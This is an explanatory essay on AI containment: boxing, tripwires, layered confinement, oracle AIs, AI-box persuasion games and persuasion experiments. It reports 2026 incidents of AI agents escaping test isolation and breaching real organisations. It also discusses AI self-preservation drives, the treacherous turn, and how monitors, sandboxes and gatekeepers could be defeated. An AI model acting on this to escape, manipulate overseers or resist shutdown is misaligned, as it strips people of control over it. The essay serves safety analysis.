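# Thinking about how to trap a smart AI: useful safety work or false confidence

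## What it means to trap an AI, and what is in dispute

AI containment means running an AI under restrictions that limit what it can do to the outside world. The debate is about whether any restrictions devised by the people in charge of an AI would do much good if it were more capable than they are.

Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI that outperforms the staff at much of their work and may be smarter than all of them. The staff do not know what its aims are. Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of good aims, since a system with bad aims and some foresight would also behave well until it had the means to do otherwise. Someone then makes a sensible-sounding proposal to keep the machine in a sealed room with no network connection or robot arms, only a screen and a keyboard. The staff would type in questions about drug design or power grids, read the answers, and decide what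 to do with them. The proposer reasons that if the machine's aims are bad, it will have no way of acting on them.

The case is less hypothetical than it once was. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company, in July. Those agents were not smarter than everyone at OpenAI, but most of the literature on containment is about a machine that would be.

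*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) defines an AI as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers intended. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, however it is built. Boxing means running an AI in isolation, so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen channels, and an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. The laboratory proposes a boxed oracle, but a company could also connect an oracle to the internet, or box an AI that does much more than answer questions.

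The proposal reflects a habit of approaching AI safety by asking how one could confine or hinder a smart and possibly hostile AI. "Trap-thinking" is a descriptive label for this habit, not an established technical term. Researchers use the terms boxing, confinement, containment and capability control.

### What an AI can do and what it wants

Capability control is the broadest of those terms. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the terminology, divided the ways of controlling a very capable AI into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, whatever it wants. Motivation selection shapes what it wants, so that it does not try to do harm. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds of motivation selection: writing the goals or rules down directly; giving the AI only modest, domestic ambitions; giving it a way to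 work out what it ought to value; and starting with a mind whose motives are already decent and making it smarter.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, also sorts capability-control methods into several kinds, including boxing. Stunting limits the AI's intellect with slow hardware or little information. Tripwires are tests, run without the AI's knowledge if possible, that shut it down if it crosses a set limit. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating benefits it.

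Incentive methods show that the two classes are not perfectly separate. In one scheme that Bostrom describes, the designers generate secret number sequences, then build an AI that values receiving them and cannot forge them. The staff hand over these "reward tokens" one at a time and destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them. The designers also cap the total value the AI can place on tokens, so that the first gives it 99% of the maximum, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes that rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries a risk below 1%. Because nearly all the remaining value is in the next token, rebellion is worth at most about 98% of the remaining value, while steady cooperation is worth about 99%. So the AI cooperates, even if rebellion would win it every later token for certain.

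The arithmetic is sound, but the scheme needs an AI that values tokens in this peculiar way, and producing one is a difficult task of motivation selection. The AI must also trust the staff to keep giving it tokens, and the staff must be able to tell whether the work they are rewarding is in their interest. The scheme therefore leaves most of the problem of the AI's goals unsolved.

Pure boxing, by contrast, can be used on a machine whose goals the laboratory does not understand at all, which is its great attraction. Getting the goals right is hard even in a toy case. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Soares and others about an AI with an off switch. If the designers give the AI too little value for being switched off, it will resist. If they give it too much, it will try to provoke its overseers into pressing the switch. If they set the value so that the AI is indifferent, it has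 reason to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Someone who knows a few results like this may well decide that boxing is more promising than getting the goals right.

### Why so many goals give a reason to get out

An AI may have no obvious reason to escape. The laboratory has not trained it to hate the staff, and an AI whose only goal is, say, to prove theorems seems to have no conflict with anyone.

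Bostrom (2012) set out the two parts of the standard answer in *The superintelligent will*. The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent agent won't necessarily have kind aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, because a few things are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already proposed a list of such "drives", which Burden and colleagues summarise as self-preservation, self-improvement, acquiring resources, and resisting changes to one's goal.

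The same reasoning applies to the theorem-prover in its sealed room. It could prove more theorems with more computers, and those are outside. The staff might switch it off or retrain it for other work, and either would stop it proving theorems. If it cares about getting answers right, it would do even better with some say over which questions people ask. The box keeps the machine from things that would serve its goal, which gives it a reason to get out even if it has no malice. The same would be true if its goal were making paperclips or calculating the digits of pi.

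The argument applies to a wide range of goals, but not all of them. An AI that cared only about its current answer, and not about what came after, might have no use for the outside world, and some designs try to exploit this. The argument also treats the AI as an agent that systematically picks whatever action best serves a goal. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously work this way, and that nobody knows whether very capable AI systems would. Some readers of Bostrom reject this picture more flatly. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who found it unclear why becoming unalterable would be an advantage to an AI, and the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to pulling the plug, at the power station if necessary.

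Kelly's point seems the weaker of the two. A machine with a goal has enough to gain from keeping it, because a version with a different goal would not pursue the first one. Clegg raises a real engineering question, but he assumes that the staff would know when to shut the machine down. Convergence gives a reason to expect escape attempts from a certain kind of agent. That is enough to make the laboratory's proposal worth examining on the assumption that the machine will work against it, though it does not prove that the machine will do so.

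### Where the idea came from

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not say what to do if it was not docile. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler with proposing to surround such machines with rules or physical confinement, so that people can examine their results and use them safely.

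Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year inside the house is about half a minute outside it. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he said, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring about release. This was the easy case, because the prisoner had an ordinary human mind running fast. Vinge expected a truly superhuman mind to differ from ours in kind, much as a dog's mind would not arrive at human insight at any speed. He also held that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it plainly inferior to machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones.

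Vinge's house analogy assumes, though he did not spell this out, that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. Masters who ignored every message would be safe from escape by this route, but they would have no reason to keep a prisoner. Nearly every later argument about boxing is in some way about this trade-off between safety and usefulness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, turned one part of the dispute into a role-playing game in 2002. He played the boxed AI, and a volunteer played the person guarding it. The work moved into academic journals about a decade later. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a long paper on controlling oracles at Oxford in 2012. A related chapter by Armstrong, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, starts from the observation that oracles seem safer than machines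 that act, and examines whether they are.

Bostrom's 2014 book set out what is still the usual position. He thought boxing had real merits: it is easy to implement, works with almost any kind of AI, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. But he warned against relying on it. In remarks reprinted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that limits on what a superintelligence can do may help in the early stages of building one, but that nobody should expect to keep the genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". He thought that in the long run safety has to come from the machine's goals. *Superintelligence 14*, the next instalment of the reading guide, reports his conclusion that the practical question is which set of methods suits the situation, rather than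 which single method is best.

### Three claims, and a charge

Vinge and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to, because people who argue about traps are often arguing about different claims. There are at least three such claims, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

The most ambitious claim is that a good enough trap solves the problem, because if the laboratory's room holds, nobody ever needs to find out the AI's motives. *Option control* says that if people could make sure an AI never has the option of taking over, its motives would stop mattering for that particular danger, though people would still have to get useful work out of it. The essay then gives what it regards as the strongest reason for thinking this unrealistic, the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If this hypothesis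 is true, the laboratory cannot rely on a locked room, and a second superintelligence would raise all the same questions as the first.

Another objection applies even if the box works. The post *Nick Bostrom’s TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* argues that the reason to hurry to build a safe AI is to have one before somebody else builds an unsafe one, and that a perfect box in one laboratory does nothing to stop another laboratory from building an unsafe AI. This seems close to decisive against the ambitious claim as it stands, and it assumes nothing about what a superintelligence could talk its way out of. A defender would have to add that everyone will use the box, or that the boxed AI will be useful enough to help deal with the others. Both claims concern politics and economics as much as containment.

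The second, more modest claim is that a trap makes harm somewhat less likely or delays it. The trap does not have to be perfect for this to be true, so Vinge's prisoner is a much weaker objection. A box that fails against a mind a million times faster than its keepers' may still hold one that is only slightly better. *Superintelligence 13* likens capability control to slowing down AI research, in that it helps in the short term while people look for something better. It also suggests that this view may be too gloomy, because a constrained AI might do nearly as much good as an unconstrained one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help to reach a more stable situation. Whether the modest claim is true depends on how capable the machine is, how much is lost by restricting it, and what people do with the extra time.

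The third claim is that designing a trap may teach researchers something even if nobody ever builds it, or if it would not hold. Bostrom gives the example of a computer with no arms and no network connection, which might still reach nearby receivers by shuffling the electrons in its circuits in the right pattern to generate radio waves. A metal mesh around the machine would block these, but the more useful lesson is that the danger was easy to miss and that there may be others like it. An exercise like this teaches people about confining an AI and about their own overconfidence. It is less clear that it teaches them anything about how to give an AI decent goals, so it will not much impress someone who thinks that goals are the whole problem.

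All three face the charge of false confidence. Bostrom mentions a mild form of it, that physical confinement might encourage a false sense of security, and says that people can avoid this by treating the box as an extra precaution rather than the main one. Critics of trap-thinking are more worried, and fear that a laboratory with a box will build a more powerful machine than it would otherwise have dared to, or will put off work on the machine's goals because the box makes that work seem less urgent.

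A hypothetical example shows how the charge bears on the modest claim. Suppose that a set of restrictions stops one escape in five. If the laboratory keeps running the same machines, it will see 20% fewer escapes. If it feels reassured and runs 25% more machines of the same kind, it will see as many escapes as before (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and if the extra machines are also more capable, it will see more. The restrictions work as designed in all three cases, but the number of escapes also depends on how people respond to them, which can't be learned by studying the restrictions alone.

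## Isolating the machine and the people who use it

The laboratory's sealed room puts a single barrier between the machine and the world. Detailed containment plans include several, starting inside the machine itself, so that a fault in one would not be enough to let the AI out. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than fifty containment ideas and sorts them into four levels, modelled on the safety systems of a nuclear power station.

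Engineers design nuclear power stations to prevent a nuclear explosion rather than contain one. They choose low-enriched fuel and a bulky core, so that a runaway reaction breaks the core apart before it can grow into an explosion. Detectors release emergency rods that absorb neutrons and stop the reaction early. A concrete building holds in the radioactive material if the core melts, and an empty zone around the site protects the population if the building fails. Turchin compares the runaway reaction to an AI that keeps improving itself without permission. Most of his measures aim to stop that process at the start, because he doubts that anything would contain the resulting AI.

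### Four levels, from the inside out

The innermost level is the design of the AI, which should make its failures harmless. A fail-safe AI halts or reports an error when it runs into trouble. Turchin also proposes making it prefer actions that it can undo, that stay within a set distance and time, and that leave its owners free to correct it. These preferences are a form of motivation selection, so they will help little if a laboratory is building a box because it cannot be sure of its AI's goals.

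At the next level, the staff limit what the AI can become and watch for the moment when it starts to work against its owners, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. They might wipe its memory between tasks so that it cannot carry out a long plan, keep its program where it cannot read it, and withhold anything written about how to build better AI. Circuit breakers, a kind of tripwire, shut the machine down if it tries to read its own code, suddenly uses much more memory, or takes bait such as a planted offer of extra computing power. Turchin bases his hopes for this level on an argument he credits to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so the decision itself is visible, perhaps for only a millisecond, and a second program could be watching for it.

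Circuit breakers need an AI whose thoughts an outsider can read. Turchin admits that the inner workings of most neural networks are opaque, and that such a system could act effectively against people without forming a plan that a person would recognise. Circuit breakers also miss honest mistakes. A robot told to clear a room of round objects might remove a person's head without any treachery to detect. Turchin borrows a slower case from the novelist Stanisław Lem, in which an AI changes the recipe for toothpaste because it has calculated that this will lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems.

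Isolation is the third level, and the one most people mean by a box. It is meant to stop an AI that has already turned against its owners from copying itself elsewhere or acting on anything beyond its own computer. Turchin thinks a laboratory that needs isolation has probably failed already, and he gives isolation roughly a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. One problem is that useful connections run both ways. For example, read-only access to the internet is hardly possible, because loading a page means sending a request. The staff could instead give the machine an old copy of the internet.

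Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) point out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that physical disconnection, or airgapping, addresses only one danger. The AI could still corrupt the tests that staff run on it, disable the monitors, or alter the hardware so that part of the AI survives a wipe.

The outermost level is for an AI that has escaped. Turchin's suggestions include shutting off segments of the internet and starting a second copy of the AI with more resources and the sole goal of stopping the first. He thinks the second copy would probably not catch up and might start a war between the two. The comparison with a power station also fails at this level, because an exclusion zone relies on contamination thinning out with distance and time, whereas an escaped AI would gain resources as it spread. These measures would therefore become less effective the longer the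 staff took to use them.

### What the layers add up to

The argument for using several layers is that their chances of failure multiply if they fail independently. Four layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in 10,000. By this logic, even weak measures are worth having. Turchin supposes thirty of them, each with a 90% chance of failing, and calculates a 4% chance that they all fail (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042).

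If that is the risk from one attempt, the chance of at least one escape in sixteen attempts is about a half, which is why Turchin wants people to use a very capable AI as rarely as they can. In his more hopeful example, the staff ask it only 1,000 questions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, and have about a 90% chance of getting through all of them safely.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Unlike a reactor, a hostile AI would look for weak points in its containment, and whatever skill got it past one layer would probably help with the next. Turchin suggests this lack of independence as one reason Yudkowsky has objected to multiplying small probabilities in this way. If there is a 1% chance that the AI finds a method that defeats all four layers at once, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred times the figure that multiplication gave. Adding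 more layers of the same kind would not reduce it.

Babcock and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the layers from failing together. They would combine different kinds of mechanisms, such as a restricted programming language and a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), because similar tools tend to share weaknesses. They would also add alarms, so that an escape attempt that gets only part of the way gives the staff a reason to shut the machine down. Otherwise, an AI could break through one layer, keep what it had gained, and start on the next one later.

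Every major sandboxing or virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any of these products could withstand an intelligence greater than ours. Turchin, who says he is relying on intuition, guesses that an AI about as capable as ten people working together could be both useful and safe to confine, and that one as capable as more than a thousand would break most of his defences.

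### A box that lets nothing out

Every design so far leaves one gap on purpose, because the owners want something from the machine. The philosopher David Chalmers considered closing that gap by creating AI in a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that is useful or interesting to us must have some effect on us, and we let information out just by looking at the simulation.

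The owners would also have to stop information from leaking in. An AI that had read human writing could learn a good deal about human psychology and then act in ways that led its observers to release it. So Chalmers would have the owners avoid talking to the AI and leave as few traces of themselves as possible in the design of its world. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would. He still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the AI is less capable and the owners can at least observe it before giving it any power over their own world.

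"Pointless" applies only to the extreme case. Turchin calls a very effectively isolated AI "rather useless", but says it could still solve abstract mathematical problems. In less extreme cases, owners can choose how much to let through. Babcock and colleagues distinguish three degrees of containment by their drawbacks.

Light containment uses convenient, ordinary tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. It suits a laboratory that does not think it has a dangerous AI yet and only wants to be sure that one does not escape before anyone notices a breakthrough. Medium containment adds moderately expensive measures, such as specialised hardware or outside supervisors whom the laboratory tests with drills. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence and permits only measures that people have strong theoretical reasons to believe are unbreakable. For example, the AI might answer a few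 yes-or-no questions, with the answers shuffled before anyone sees them.

Babcock and colleagues doubt that a laboratory in a race would accept heavy containment, because the laboratory would fall behind its rivals. They also worry that if containment is even irritating, a researcher will eventually break something important to get round it. The two main approaches to safety also conflict. An AI needs information about people's preferences to learn what they value, but the same information would help it manipulate them.

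One of the three, Roman Yampolskiy, later took a harsher view in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He called capability-control methods "at best temporary safety measures" and held that there is no such thing as partial safety when human existence is at stake. He was considering the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The guidelines claim only that containment lets researchers test an AI while they work on its goals, and his argument does not refute that claim for weaker machines.

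*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post from a 2022 training programme for safety researchers, proposes that staff open a channel to the AI only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. Each channel gives the staff information that helps them study the AI, but it also gives the AI an opening to influence them. The expected harm is roughly the added chance of an escape multiplied by the harm an escape would do. If an escape would do 10,000 times as much harm as a test does good, for instance, the test is worth running only if it adds less than one in 10,000 to the chance of escape.

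By this standard, an automatic test that returns a single percentage is much better than having people read all of the AI's output. The same reasoning has led some people to restrict the AI's answers, in some designs to a short list. It also implies that once an AI is capable enough, the laboratory should remove some of its tools for looking inside the machine, and some of the people who use them, unless they bring in a great deal of information. Many safety researchers would dislike this conclusion.

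The rule is hard to apply. The post warns that it is hard to predict the value of an experiment, and probably just as hard to predict how persuasive an unfamiliar machine will be. A short message can also do more damage than a long one if the reader has to act on it at once.

### Games with a human gatekeeper

If the hardware holds, the remaining weak point is the gatekeeper, the person who reads the AI's output and could release it. Yudkowsky devised his role-playing game for people who said they could not imagine being persuaded to release an AI. The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words does not count. The rules forbid real bribes and threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason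 or none.

Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, which he played in March and July 2002. He would have owed his opponents $10 and $20 if they had kept him in the box, but he won both games. RationalWiki's *AI-box experiment* quotes him on three later games, one won and two lost, with stakes of up to $5,000. His total of three wins in five games matches the count in *AI-Box Experiment*, another online account.

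Later players had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after losing an earlier game as the AI. The gatekeeper let the AI out in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but not in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*. Including Yudkowsky's five games, the AI side won five of ten. This is not an escape rate, because nobody keeps a register of games and players may be more likely to write up some results than others.

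The wins cast doubt on the claim that conversation alone could never get a determined person to open the box. A few determined people did open it, and the player on the other side was only human. It is much harder to say how often this would happen outside the game, or why it happened at all.

The players agree to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason is that critics would tell themselves they would never have fallen for it if they read a transcript, but can't be so sure without knowing what happened. This is a fair point about psychology, but the secrecy also prevents others from checking whether the gatekeeper gave way to something that would work on a real guard or only in a game, and from learning how to resist.

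The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky would play only people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. A writer in *AI in a box* suspected that searching for such people selected for those with some sympathy for his argument. Both of Yudkowsky's losses came in later games, which had higher stakes. People may hold out better when they have more to lose, but two games are too few to show that.

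The game is also only a role-play, so a gatekeeper who opens the box loses a few dollars, whereas a real one might release something catastrophic. A commenter on one of the lost games said he would often answer a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking some other clever people. The rules do not allow this. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed, and the gatekeeper has no committee to consult.

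Other features of the game make the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be in reality. The conversation can end after two hours, the AI player is not superhuman, and any cure for cancer the player offers is imaginary. No one can calculate how far the differences between the game and reality offset each other. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### How persuasive AI is when researchers measure it

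The evidence about persuasion in general is now much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

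To give the humans a good chance, the researchers offered the best persuaders prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research on those topics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
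| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them. They improved by 1.0 point, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace, with messages of roughly 50 words that took about a minute and a half to arrive. Without these limits, it produced nearly 300 words in under a second.

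The fourth experiment used real money. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results make it hard to argue that people resist persuasion by a machine more easily than persuasion by a person. They are less informative about whether a trained guard would let an AI out of its box. The participants had no instructions to resist, and they had no reason to suspect a hostile machine because the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the donation experiment, they could lose at most £1. Someone who gives 20 pence more to a children's charity has not broken a promise or overridden a rule, and may well be pleased to have given it.

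Participants who began by opposing the proposal are perhaps the closest match to a gatekeeper. Of those who talked to the AI, 48% ended up supporting the proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. This is a large effect, but changing one's mind about a policy in a survey has no consequences. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, which is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to train gatekeepers.

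In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. Participants talked to a stranger for a quarter of an hour, while a gatekeeper might work with the same AI every day and come to rely on it. The AI in the experiments was not a superintelligence. It also had to shift people's views on average, whereas a boxed AI needs to succeed only once with somebody who can release it. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

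### Protecting the gatekeeper

The experiments also suggest that a laboratory could limit the length and speed of an AI's messages, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and the laboratory would lose much of the output it built the AI to produce, so this precaution also trades usefulness for safety.

Delay may also help. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the researchers went back to the participants and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They took no measurements in between, so nobody knows whether a gatekeeper who waited a day or a week would get any of that benefit.

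Turchin would add a rule that no single person can let the AI out. He would also have a second person supervise each operator, and have the machine shut down if it attempts manipulation. His model is aviation. He says pilots make several mistakes an hour, but accidents happen only about once in a million flights because a second pilot and other safeguards catch the mistakes. The 2022 post on social engineering seems to conflict with adding supervisors, since it counts every additional person who reads the AI's output as another point of failure.

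Both can be right, depending on what one persuaded person can do. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three people, independently. If all three must agree to release it, it succeeds one time in 1,000. If any of them could release it alone, for instance by plugging in a cable, it succeeds about 27% of the time. The assumption of independence is again doubtful, because an argument that works on one engineer may well work on a colleague with the same training.

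The post's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing a language model called LaMDA. He came to think of it as "a sweet kid", made confidential information about it public and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA was not a hostile superintelligence and had probably not planned any of this. Lemoine did not release it, but he went well outside the rules of his job on its behalf.

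### Rooms that were not sealed

The games and experiments assume that the conversation is the AI's only way out. In 2026 several environments that laboratories believed to be isolated turned out not to be. According to METR, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work over the summer or autumn.

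A defender of boxing can say that these failures came from careless boxing, and that a burglary through an unlocked door is no evidence against locks. This is a reasonable reply to Vinge and Chalmers, who were asking whether even a well-made box could hold a mind far beyond ours. A mistake in setting up a box for a weaker system is not evidence either way on that question.

The reply is weaker when the question is whether a laboratory should rely on its box. The laboratory has the box its staff set up, perhaps in a hurry, not the best one anyone could build. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that "User error can negate most defenses". If a barrier is unbreakable when staff configure it correctly, but they leave a hole in 2% of runs, making the barrier stronger will not confine those runs.

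The same mistake also matters more as AI improves. An ordinary program in a badly configured test environment usually does no harm, because it does not search for a way out. A capable agent pursuing a goal may find the flaw and use it, even if escaping is not its goal. A laboratory's containment may therefore become less reliable over time even if its staff remain just as careful.

In the September incident, the agent got past a restriction that was in place, so the comparison to an unlocked door fits less well. This is evidence against that restriction, but weaker evidence against layered confinement, because OpenAI noticed what had happened and stopped the run, which is what an alarm is meant to make possible. The Anthropic case is more worrying in this respect, since about three months passed between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure.

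These incidents don't give us a failure rate. To calculate one, we would need to know how many comparable runs stayed inside their limits, and how serious the escapes would have been without any restrictions. But the incidents involved two leading AI companies within about six months, and both had strong reasons to get isolation right. It seems fair to treat configuration errors as part of the normal performance of boxes until laboratories can show otherwise. They could start by having an independent tester try to escape each environment before they put an AI in it.

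## The oracle proposal: an AI that only answers questions

Even a well-tested box has to let answers out. People who propose an oracle hope that an AI that only answers questions would cause less trouble than one that acts. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. *Thinking inside the box*, his 2012 paper with Armstrong and Sandberg, concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

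Their oracle runs on a limited amount of hardware in a known place. The staff can switch it off without destroying it, and can reset it to an earlier state. Its background knowledge is in a separate store that it can read but not alter, and the staff can disconnect this store. Resetting the oracle after every question hinders long plans, as Turchin's memory wipes do, but the people who read the answers may still carry information from one session to the next, for instance by quoting an old answer in a new question.

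Armstrong's companion chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to prefer oracles even if a clever one could talk its way out. If libertarians, communists and several religious groups each wanted to build a safe AI that acts in the world, each group would have to give it most of their own values, so they would build different machines. But they would all want the same kind of safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. A full account of anyone's values would be very long, and an oracle's designers could apparently leave most of it out. Armstrong thinks this makes a safe oracle many orders of magnitude easier to build, though he cautions against taking the estimate too literally. The argument works only if "answers accurately" is easy to define.

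### Controls on the oracle

Armstrong sorts the ways of controlling an oracle into a few families. He thinks the physical ones work best when they are crude. An oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock through a blinking light, but it has no limbs to kick down a wall. People understand such barriers well and can add as many as they like. But physical barriers don't control the content of the oracle's answers, so it could still describe a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw that nobody can detect.

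Other controls limit what the oracle can learn or say. If it may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", it will need much longer to persuade anyone to do anything. But the staff will then ask more questions to get the same information, and the oracle can still influence people through its answers. Armstrong ranks resetting the oracle as more useful than running it inside nested simulated computers, and both as more useful than restricting the information it receives. People cannot tell how much a superintelligence would work out from the wording of a question.

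The staff can also check the oracle's answers by asking only questions that people could answer given enough time, then verifying a random sample. They would choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could guess which questions were tests might answer those differently. Armstrong says that a thousand checked answers would give a good estimate of its trustworthiness, however many questions the staff asked. If all thousand are right, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%.

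Checking a sample of the oracle's answers works well for catching ordinary mistakes but is unlikely to catch a rare lie. If the oracle gives a million answers and lies in one, checking a thousand at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the lie. The staff also cannot check the answers they most want, which are to questions that people could not answer themselves.

Researchers could put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would go undetected only if all of them happened to tell the same one, which is unlikely if they have different aims and don't know one another's. If one laboratory builds all the oracles from the same data, they may be too similar for this to work.

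Armstrong sees the most room for progress in the last family, motivation selection, but he also sees a conflict. Designers can teach an AI to behave well by rewarding it, without defining good behaviour, but then they can't easily tell what it has learned. An explicit rule or goal would be easier to check, if they could write one. Even "stay in the box" requires defining what must stay there. The definition would have to cover the machine, copies of its program, copies with small changes, and any set of separate programs that together do what the oracle would have done.

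### What counts as an accurate answer

"Answer accurately" is hard to define for a similar reason. Suppose the staff ask whether a new drug is safe. If the designers penalise the oracle for every false statement, it can avoid all penalties by answering "undetermined" to everything. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this useless oracle with one that oversimplifies. An oracle that oversimplifies might answer "yes" about a drug that is safe for most patients but would kill a few.

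A complete answer would have neither fault, but nobody could read it, because it would list every effect of every dose on every kind of patient. The oracle has to leave most of this out. Whether an omission is harmless depends on what the readers care about, so the designers need at least some of the values that Armstrong's libertarians and communists were supposed to manage without. They need fewer than they would for a machine that runs a country, and the groups would agree about many of them, so a weaker form of his argument still holds.

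Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can also give it an incentive to influence the outside world. It could steer people towards easier questions or, as Bostrom pointed out in his 2014 book, make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Some designs score an oracle only on answers nobody reads, in an attempt to remove this incentive.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom consider oracles safer when their subject is limited. A machine that knows a great deal of chemistry and no psychology would have trouble manipulating the chemist who reads its answers. The staff can also say more precisely what they want from an answer about protein folding than from one about tax reform. However, many of the most valuable questions are about people. An oracle that forecasts the economy well must predict how people will react to news, so the staff can't keep it ignorant of psychology.

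Even an oracle that worked perfectly would make its owner dangerous. A reader of one essay on the subject imagined somebody asking how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked. Bostrom argued that an oracle would be a source of immense power, that its operator might use that power illegitimately, and that using the oracle could be extremely dangerous for the operator too. Competition makes these risks worse, because a team that fears losing to another has reason to reset its oracle less often, allow longer answers, and act on them before anyone has checked them. If the economy comes to depend on the oracle, people may not dare to switch it off whatever it does, and the easy reset in the design will be of little use.

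### Why answering takes a goal

Yudkowsky had attacked the proposal in a 2008 essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, four years before the Oxford paper. "Friendly AI" was his name for an AI that shares human values closely enough to be safe. He had often heard people say that an AI which only answers questions would not need to be Friendly, because it would need no goals. He replied that "the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think".

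A hard question has a vast number of possible answers, nearly all of them worthless. To find a good one, an oracle must choose what information to gather, which methods to try, and perhaps how to rewrite its own program. A person who is asked the time and says "7:30" doesn't notice pursuing a goal. Yudkowsky says this is because the work is hidden in a highly developed brain and in a watch that the person once chose and bought. An oracle's designers would have to supply everything that does this work.

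The usual next suggestion is to give the AI a further goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. Yudkowsky points out that no physical machine could satisfy this goal. Even a spinning hard drive's gravity slightly moves nearby objects, and such disturbances can grow into large ones. If every effect counts as infinitely bad, so does every action available to the AI, and the goal gives it no way to choose between them. If only important effects count, the designers must define which effects are important.

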